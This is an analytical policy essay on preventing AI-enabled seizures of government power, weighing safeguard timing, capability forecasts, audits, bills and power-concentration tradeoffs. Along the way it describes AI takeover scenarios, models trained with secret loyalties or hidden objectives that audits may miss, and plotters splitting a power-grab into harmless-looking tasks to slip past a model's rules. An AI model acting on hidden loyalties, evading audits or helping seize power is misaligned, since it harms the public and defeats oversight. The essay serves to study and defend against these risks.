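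The public's bargaining power is another reason not to wait. If rulers make concessions because they need people's work and taxes, people should secure those concessions before machines can provide both. American unemployment is 4 per cent, so workers still have most of this leverage. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that wages might rise in the short term and AI tools could help large numbers of people act together. This is a good reason to act before automation is widespread, but not evidence that the deadline is close.

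### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

People find it easier to agree on fair rules when they don't know who will benefit from unfair ones. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied this idea to constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). AI companies and political parties might likewise accept limits on whoever gets ahead, because each of them could be left behind.

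Suppose three rivals are equally likely to gain total control. Each values winning at 100, losing at 0 and an agreement to keep power divided at 60. Refusing the agreement is worth 33 on average, so all three sign. If one rival's chance of winning then rises to 90 per cent before the agreement is in force, refusing is worth 90 to that rival, so it withdraws. Any rival whose chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent would do the same.

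The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another, so they may still be uncertain enough about who will lead to agree to limits. A president has less of this uncertainty because he already commands the army, but his party can expect to lose an election some day and may want limits that would bind its opponents. Hadshar doubts that people will suddenly become sensible once they see how much they could lose, because this does not seem to have happened before.

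### Contracts being written now

Officials who draft the Pentagon's next AI contract will probably start from the last one, and a supplier that has accepted its "any lawful use" provision will find it awkward to object later. Rules about whose orders a military system follows could become hard to change in a similar way. If an army has trained thousands of people to work with machines that put the president's commands above the law, changing the rule means retraining the people and retesting the machines.

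Dean Ball uses much the same reasoning to argue for caution. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told Robert Wiblin in September 2025, before he worked for OpenAI, meaning that early rules are hard to change even if they turn out badly. But contracts are as hard to change as laws, and the Pentagon can't buy AI without agreeing to some terms, so it can't wait to set them until everyone understands the technology better. This argument for early work is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on a forecast. But it applies mainly to decisions that officials are already making, and gives little reason to write rules now for machines that nobody is about to buy.

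### How much warning would there be?

A funder can safely wait for signs that someone is preparing to seize power only if those signs will appear early enough for others to react, and a plotter would try to hide them. AI companies already use some models internally without releasing them, so outsiders may not know what the best systems can do. Three METR researchers had to spend weeks at Anthropic examining private data just to estimate how much AI had accelerated the company's research, and executives planning a coup would be unlikely to allow that access.

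If capture happened gradually, there might never be an obvious moment to raise the alarm. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that people will need AI to decide what deserves their attention, and is especially concerned about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information. If the AI systems they rely on are biased towards the people gaining power, those best placed to warn the public may be among the last to notice the capture.

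Institutions also need time to respond. Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law after the first clear sign of capture. If AI keeps advancing at twice its historical rate, as METR estimates it recently has at Anthropic, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years used to. A four-year presidential term would bring eight years' worth. 80,000 Hours suggests that very fast progress could leave elections too far apart to have much influence.

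Some routes to capture would give more warning. Democratic backsliding usually takes years, and an army could hardly hide the purchase of enough armed robots to take a capital. But the purchase would not show whose orders the robots would follow in a crisis, and a software update could change that overnight.

### How soon could AI overthrow a government?

The most alarming recent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He said out-of-control AI systems might try to overthrow a government, and might even succeed, as early as 2027. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and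 that even a president would be as powerless to stop them as one person facing the American military.

Christiano was more specific in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on the blog thezvi. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In September he had estimated 4 per cent for one year and 15 per cent for three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

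Several results had alarmed Christiano. On a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, the share that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to around 40 per cent in the year to November. He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. He raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds. He expects progress to slow eventually, but sees no evidence that it will within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

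Christiano stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, not based on a mathematical model. Infobae also cites Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

These forecasts are about AI takeover, but part of the reasoning also applies to human captors. In October, Christiano saw a "real chance" that within six to 18 months AI systems would exist that humanity could hardly defeat in a fight, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. His estimate concerns what AI will be able to do, whoever directs it. A president could seize power with weaker systems than a rogue AI would need, because he already has lawful authority and an army. Forethought points out that advanced AI could help a plotter find legal weaknesses in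 a constitution's safeguards, which would not require robots.

Anyone using AI to seize a state would also need the systems to follow their instructions, and Christiano thinks developers are not very good at directing what they build. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that such systems exist within a year, a 50 per cent chance that people can then control them, and a 5 per cent chance that a group with access then uses them to seize a state. The chance of capture by this route in that year is about 0.8 per cent (0.33 × 0.50 × 0.05). That is high for an established democracy, but far below the one-in-three chance that the systems exist.

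### Slower forecasts, and faster ones that keep changing

Most of the specialists surveyed expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between 20 April and 11 May, of when AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) thought AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039. Together these answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

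The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects rapid progress but has changed its dates repeatedly. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to take over its own development in 2027. At the end of that year it postponed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

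Mowshowitz takes a position between these groups and Christiano's critics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project, reported by The Independent | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, in the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
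| April to May 2026 | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |
| April to May 2026 | Superforecasters in the same survey | AGI | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz, on thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50 per cent in 2027 |
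| November 2026 | Christiano, quoted on thezvi | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |

The forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. To count as AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company's secret system would therefore not count, however powerful it was. Seizing power also would not require AI that outperforms top professionals in unrelated fields such as accounting.

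The slower forecasters have also been badly wrong about recent progress. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same panel, found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI reached that milestone in November 2026, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

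Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the survey's median of 2050, especially as the survey predates the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

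The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is a reason for caution about the earliest dates. In August, even its most bullish member gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that METR's November report implied. That report covered one company, but it influenced the group's new forecast more than anything else. Another surprise could move the dates just as far in the other direction.

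Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or output by now. This matters because some routes to capture depend on how widely governments and armies have adopted AI, while others depend only on how capable it is. Ball told Wiblin that it would take decades to build AI into physical systems, and worried that the armed forces were adopting it too slowly. If he is right, an automated army may be a long way off, but a few people in a company could secretly use a superhuman system much sooner.

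Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, sees no credible way for AI to wipe out humanity in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. He expects it to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation. His doubts about extinction offer little reassurance about capture, because a dictator could take control without wiping out humanity.

A funder can act without deciding which forecasters are right. Suppose one group puts the chance of AI that could overthrow a government by the end of 2028 at 50 per cent, and another puts it at 2 per cent. A funder who gives the second group four times as much weight still arrives at about 12 per cent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2). If a safeguard takes two years to build, that chance is large enough to justify starting on it. Mowshowitz sensibly adds that any plan should need no more time than 2027 allows, and should still work if the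 crucial events come later.

### The case for waiting

Ball told Wiblin that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem", but he thought most proposals for governing AI were premature. He fears legislators could target the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. He also fears they could create a regulator that the AI industry comes to control, or restrict open models, whose files anyone can download. Ball thinks open models could stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, though he accepts that these models may be a terrible idea.

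Early rules may also rely on a measure that soon stops working. Many proposed AI laws would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, these laws would miss those models. Ball would rather regulate companies based on their research and development spending, which they already track carefully for tax purposes.

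Waiting also lets knowledge and money grow, but the extra money would be of little use in a country where a would-be ruler had banned the foundation's work. At a real return of 5 per cent, $1 million grows to about $1.63 million in ten years. Researchers will know more about the systems by then, and AI may do much of the research for them. Ball thinks AI might even make new kinds of institution possible. But a would-be ruler would have better AI too.

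Ball's own record suggests that a sensible wait before acting can be short. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, the next year because new models that reason step by step had impressed him. He also makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. So he disagrees with those who want early action mainly about ambitious rules.

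David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads, so it could hardly have planned for traffic jams or suburbs.

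Collingridge's dilemma supports both sides, since it predicts that early rules will be badly aimed and late ones hard to adopt. Capture would make late rules even harder to adopt. Governments could still tax and regulate cars after people came to depend on them, but a captured government would be run by the person the rules were meant to restrain. Early rules against capture may also be better aimed than usual, because people already know far more about coups and dictators than that commission knew about traffic.

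Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a two-year military contract lets both sides reconsider its terms much sooner than a 20-year one. But a safeguard against a would-be ruler must also be hard for him to remove. One way to meet both requirements is to let a legislature revise the safeguard easily but give the president no power to suspend it.

### An example of acting now or later

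Whether to act now or wait depends on how likely a safeguard is to fit the problem and how likely a government is to adopt it. Suppose a safeguard designed now has a 30 per cent chance of fitting and a 60 per cent chance of adoption. If these chances are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of success (0.30 × 0.60). Suppose one designed in ten years has an 80 per cent chance of fitting, because people will understand the danger better, but only a 20 per cent chance of adoption, because powerful people will have more to lose from it. On the same assumption, it has a 16 per cent chance of success (0.80 × 0.20).

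Acting now is slightly better with these invented numbers, but a small change in them could reverse that. The chance of adoption later deserves the most debate, because it is the hardest to predict and would have to change the least to reverse the result.

| Chance of adoption later | Success if designed later | Success if designed now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 18% | Now |
| 20% | 16% | 18% | Now |
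| 22.5% | 18% | 18% | Equal |
| 50% | 40% | 18% | Later |

A failed coup that frightened the public might raise the chance of later adoption to 50 per cent, and waiting would then be more than twice as good. If the coup succeeded, the chance would be close to zero. People who expect a warning and a free legislature able to act on it should therefore be more willing to wait than those who expect neither.

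A funder with enough money could also try now and try again later. If the first attempt never made the second harder, at least one would succeed about 31 per cent of the time (1 − 0.82 × 0.84). Ball worries that a bad early rule would block a better one. If any safeguard adopted now, good or bad, ruled out a second attempt, the funder could try again only in the 40 per cent of cases where the first safeguard was not adopted. The total chance of success would then fall to about 24 per cent (0.18 + 0.40 × 0.16). That is still better than the 16 per cent from waiting, provided that a badly designed safeguard does not itself help someone seize power.

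## What can be done now, and could it backfire?

To prevent an AI-enabled coup, Forethought wants AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. It wants governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Some of these measures already exist, but nobody has tested them against a real attempt to seize power.

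### Rules for the AI systems themselves

An AI company can train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and publish the rule so that outsiders can compare it with what the models do. Anthropic did this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, ruled out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

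Such rules are a cheap defence against a plotter who only rents a model. They offer much less protection against whoever controls the training, who can make a version without them. Anthropic's constitution covers the models the company offers to the public, but not all those it trains for specialised uses. A plotter could also divide a plan into tasks that look harmless, such as asking a model to rank army officers by how often they have criticised the president without saying what the list is for. 80,000 Hours recommends "red-teaming" these documents, which means searching them for gaps that would let a model help with a power grab.

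Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025): AI agents should obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. Companies would not have to decide which governments are legitimate, because courts already interpret the law. The armed forces and ministries would benefit most, and a legislature could require this behaviour in every AI agent they buy.

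A leader who erodes democracy from within changes the law first, so an AI system that obeyed every valid statute would help enforce one that closed opposition newspapers. A system trained to judge whether laws are legitimate might refuse, but then the company that trained it would have decided which laws deserve obedience. Lawyers also disagree about what is legal, and a military system might have only seconds to decide. It would be more realistic for AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders and refer doubtful ones to a human lawyer outside the chain of command.

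### Looking for secret loyalties

Rules are little use if a model only appears to follow them. In a loyalty audit, outside experts check for this by questioning the model, studying its inner workings and inspecting its training records. In 2025, Anthropic tested similar methods by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had only a customer's access to the model, did not.

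That is encouraging, but the developers in this exercise wanted the auditors to have a fair chance. A chief executive who had built a loyalty into a model would try to deny auditors the access that the successful teams had. Auditors would also have to repeat their work after every major update.

American developers may soon have to hire auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to be audited yearly and would bar auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008.

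The yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which doesn't have to mention secret loyalties. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes a model that deceives its developer, but has no separate entry for a developer whose model deceives other people.

### Sharing access and choosing suppliers

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the strongest AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. A congressional committee with its own AI system could check an agency's account of a surveillance programme. A court could search a million pages of records while the case still mattered. Companies would have to offer the access, and legislatures would have to hire people who could use it. Congress closed its own advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

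Access to frontier models is a poor safeguard if the executive decides who has it. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, says American officials have been limiting some of these models to select groups of trusted partners. A president could leave a troublesome committee off the list, so the law would have to guarantee the committee access. The committee would also be relying on a system made by one of the companies it oversees, so it should compare that system's answers with those from a rival company's.

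Using several suppliers can protect a government from a secret loyalty in one supplier's system. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built one in. If the government requires at least two of their systems to approve any major action, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier. If each system can act alone, however, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14 per cent. The suppliers might also share a weakness, for example because they trained their models on one another's output. Using several suppliers also wouldn't stop a president whom all three systems obeyed.

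80,000 Hours also wants contracts between AI companies and governments to prevent anyone from gaining too much influence. A contract could forbid the use of a military system against the legislature, or bar either side from altering the model without the other's knowledge. A legislature could require the same terms in every contract, so the government could not avoid them by switching from a supplier like Anthropic to one willing to drop them.

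### Whistleblowers and transparency

Employees may be the first to notice that someone is misusing an AI system, and legal protection makes it safer for them to report it. In October OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed it was because they had put safety before the company's near-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That is one side's account, but such a firing might make colleagues hesitate to speak up. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June included protections for whistleblowers (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), but the summary of their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, lists none.

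Automation could weaken this safeguard. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that an AI company that replaces its researchers and engineers also loses the oversight they provide, including through their friends and professional contacts. If 30 employees know about a plot and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent. With three employees, it is 14 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the three would report the plot would rise to 49 per cent.

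A whistleblower also needs somebody safe to tell. Reporting a president's plot to a department run by one of the plotters would be pointless, so the law should let employees report to legislators or judges, even about classified projects.

Transparency rules require disclosure without relying on anyone's courage. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which would make it harder to keep a powerful system secret. State attorneys general could ask to receive reports and could sue for penalties, so federal officials would find it harder to conceal a problem. But companies could remove details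 from published reports to protect national security or trade secrets, and a list of a model's capabilities doesn't show who is giving it orders.

### Do the American bills restrain the government?

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Another, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft. Trahan has summarised the third, a revised FRONTIER Act, but had not released its full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

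| Bill | Who would check the models | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Independent organisations licensed by the government | Temporary orders to suspend or restrict it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refusing the approval it needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Blocking its release, or issuing an emergency order |

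The duties that Hashim and colleagues describe all fall on companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An illegal coup would not fall under that exclusion, but it probably would not meet the definition anyway. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. A president's use of obedient AI to watch judges and harass newspapers would meet none of these conditions.

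The bill limits what the government can do to companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order against a model and a 90-day final order, and could renew the final order only after a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. These are good protections, though a court might not act quickly enough. The California court took six months to rule in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

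The July version also has weaknesses as a check on companies. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that only a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary for AI security, the official responsible for most of the work. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

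Rules on the government's own use of AI are more likely to appear in other legislation. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 defence authorisation act has provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have ordered a study of "jawboning", or informal government pressure on AI companies.

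Congress may soon pay more attention to this side of the problem. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate surveillance, government technology and the White House's ties to industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Investigations need only a majority, but a law restraining the president would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

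### Company power against state power

A measure that makes it harder for a company to seize power can make it easier for government officials to do so, as 80,000 Hours warns. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could use that power to stop a rogue system, but it might also find a pretext to threaten a company that refused to help the president. The bill also covers only systems offered to others, so it would miss a secret model that a chief executive kept for a coup.

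Suppose the chance of capture is 6 per cent through heads of government and 3 per cent through company leaders. A law that gave the government power over companies might halve the company risk but raise the government risk by a third, which would increase the total from 9 to 9.5 per cent. If court review and reports to Congress halved the increase in government risk, the total would be 8.5 per cent. The same power could therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on who supervises it.

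Leicht thinks the American government will take control of frontier AI regardless of such worries. States have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, from tanks to supercomputers. The government failed to control encryption in the "Crypto Wars", but AI depends on huge data centres, vulnerable investments and the government's goodwill. Officials could also use the best AI to monitor chips and rival developers, which might make their control last.

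Governments can gain control over AI without anyone plotting it if frightened officials ask for a say in what companies release and the companies agree, partly because their own products alarm them. Leicht observed in August that control of AI policy was moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. In October, the White House put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of its Super Intelligence Force.

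Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, and proposes dividing control instead of resisting it. Intelligence agencies would share power with civilian ones, the executive with the legislature, and the government with outside organisations. All three frontier bills would give a large role to a civilian department. FRONTIER and MONITOR would also involve outside organisations, whereas SAFE would rely on the government's own evaluators. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and government evaluators are probably harder for a company to influence than outside ones. But a president can influence them more easily, so SAFE may be the worst of the three at dividing power even if it is the best at controlling companies.

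Leaving companies alone has the opposite problem. The Trump administration relies on an agreement about safety principles that the president called "morally binding". Schiff objects that the industry's profit motive is too strong for it to police itself, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The firmer blueprint OpenAI proposed in June would turn state AI laws into federal law, strengthen the federal body that tests AI and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single set of rules would be simpler, but a powerful company would then have only one government to win over. The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both let states keep stronger laws.

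### Power outside companies and governments

Some researchers would give more power to people on neither side. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues at Oxford argued that AI safety research had given too little attention to surveillance and censorship. Their concerns include systems that governments already use, which most safeguards against a future coup would leave in place.

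*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information bargain together over its use in AI. A newspaper that sells an article has little bargaining power, because copying costs almost nothing and a company can usually find something similar elsewhere. If most journalists, scientists or artists pooled their rights in an organisation they trusted, it could withhold a whole category of material and so demand payment, reports on how companies use the data, and limits on what they build with it.

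Producers would have to form these organisations, and governments would have to make clear that forming them does not break competition law. Vincent and colleagues prefer this approach to relying on regulation alone because AI companies have so much political influence. They also doubt that open models would spread power widely enough, since the best closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit from open ones.

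Bargaining over data could bring displaced illustrators and translators some income and influence. That influence would shrink if AI systems learned mainly from their own experiments or from problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies already have models trained on decades of human work. People who produce data therefore have more leverage now than they are likely to have later. They have very little leverage over a government that can seize the data.

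Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies. This would let people outside those companies work on advanced AI without releasing every model to the public. Its independence would depend on who paid for it. If it relied on one government's grants or one company's computing power, it could lose that support as soon as it became inconvenient to the provider.

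### Could concentrated power make us safer?

Spreading AI widely has its own dangers, and some people accept a degree of concentration as protection against them. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons. A developer without competitors would have less incentive to neglect safety, which might reduce the risk of AI takeover. There would be no risk of war between great powers if one country held all the power. And far fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons if only one organisation had the dangerous capabilities.

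A made-up example shows why the argument about weapons is tempting. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse or theft. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent. With one, it is 1 per cent. But suppose a single organisation also has a 10 per cent chance of using its monopoly to capture the state, compared with 1 per cent if there are 20.

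| Arrangement | Chance of a misuse catastrophe | Chance of capture | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 organisations | 18% | 1% | 19% |
| One organisation | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 20 organisations with better safeguards | 4% | 1% | 5% |

In the last row, safeguards cut each organisation's risk of misuse from 1 to 0.2 per cent. In this example, careful distribution is better than concentration, which is better than careless distribution. 80,000 Hours similarly replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods could reduce the other risks without a dictator. Some measures help with both problems. For example, audits of a model's goals make it harder for a person or an AI system to tamper with those goals.

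The race to a monopoly could also be more dangerous than the monopoly itself. If two countries believe that the winner will rule the world, each has more reason to cut corners on safety or attack first. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentration would reduce other AI risks overall. The case for restricting access is strongest for a few specific abilities, such as designing pathogens. A company can withhold those and still share the abilities that courts and newspapers need.

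### Stopping before superintelligence

If nobody builds superintelligence, it cannot seize power and nobody can use it to do so. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their definition of superintelligence includes systems capable of dominating humans by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This is much closer to authoritarian capture than anything in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

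A halt has an advantage over most other safeguards because it does not require anyone to detect a secret loyalty or decide whose use of AI is legitimate. But the announced ban applies to companies. If it did not also bind government laboratories, the state could become the only possible owner of superintelligence, which would be the worst outcome for anyone worried about a president using AI to seize power.

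Other countries would have to stop too. An American ban that China ignored would make an autocracy more likely to overtake the democracies, one of the two routes to which nonplus assigned the most risk. An international ban would need inspectors with access to large data centres, and their job would get harder as training became cheaper. An agency strong enough to enforce such a ban everywhere would need limits on its own power. A ban would also leave governments free to use today's AI to surveil people and weaken democracy.

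Slowing AI development is less drastic and has more powerful supporters. Amodei called for slower development in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Slower development could give courts and legislatures time to prepare, but most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

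Trump dismissed the executives' appeal and called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for proposals including bans on superintelligence, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The danger of sounding the alarm

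Publicity could make capture more likely. 80,000 Hours warns that it could give ambitious people ideas, provoke opposition from those who stand to gain from concentrated power, or start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to.

Rulers can see the appeal of AI soldiers who never disobey without reading research on the subject. A detailed plan for seizing power with AI is more dangerous, because it could show a plotter which safeguard to remove first. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, to detailed descriptions of how a seizure of power might unfold. Auditors also need to keep some tests secret, since a developer who knows every test in advance can prepare a model to pass them.

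Some opposition will come from people who don't seek power for themselves. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Party loyalty may be a bigger obstacle. If Democrats proposed limits on the president's use of AI now, Republicans would probably see them as an attack on Trump, even though the limits would also bind the next Democratic president. 80,000 Hours suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

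A scramble for power is the hardest of these dangers to control, because it can begin among people who would rather leave power divided. Suppose a leader values divided power at 60, trying to seize power at 50 because the attempt is risky, and living under a rival who has seized power at 0. If the leader holds back, the expected value is 60 multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back. Seizing power becomes the better choice once the chance of the rival doing so first exceeds one in six. A public warning that raised the leader's estimate of that chance from 10 to 20 per cent could lead a leader who preferred divided power to try to seize it. A warning that came with inspections of both sides could have the opposite effect, because each could see that the other was not preparing to seize power.

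## Do the two causes compete, and how can a funder compare them?

Warnings about capture could also do harm by drawing attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. The evidence is better on whether they divert attention than on whether they divert money, and it covers the general public better than the legislators and foundations who decide what to fund.

### Do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

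*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons). Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

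Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. Participants in the third experiment thought the immediate harms were more likely than the catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read.

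In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few would appear to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance, and their third and largest experiment found no such drop.

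This is fairly good evidence that people who hear about one danger from AI do not stop caring about the others. But participants gave their main answers as separate ratings, so they could rate one concern higher without rating another lower. A funder with a fixed budget can give more to one cause only by giving less to another. The headlines were also about AI threatening humanity, and people might react differently to a warning about their own president. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A legislative committee, for example, can hold only so many hearings in a year, even if its members become more worried about every danger.

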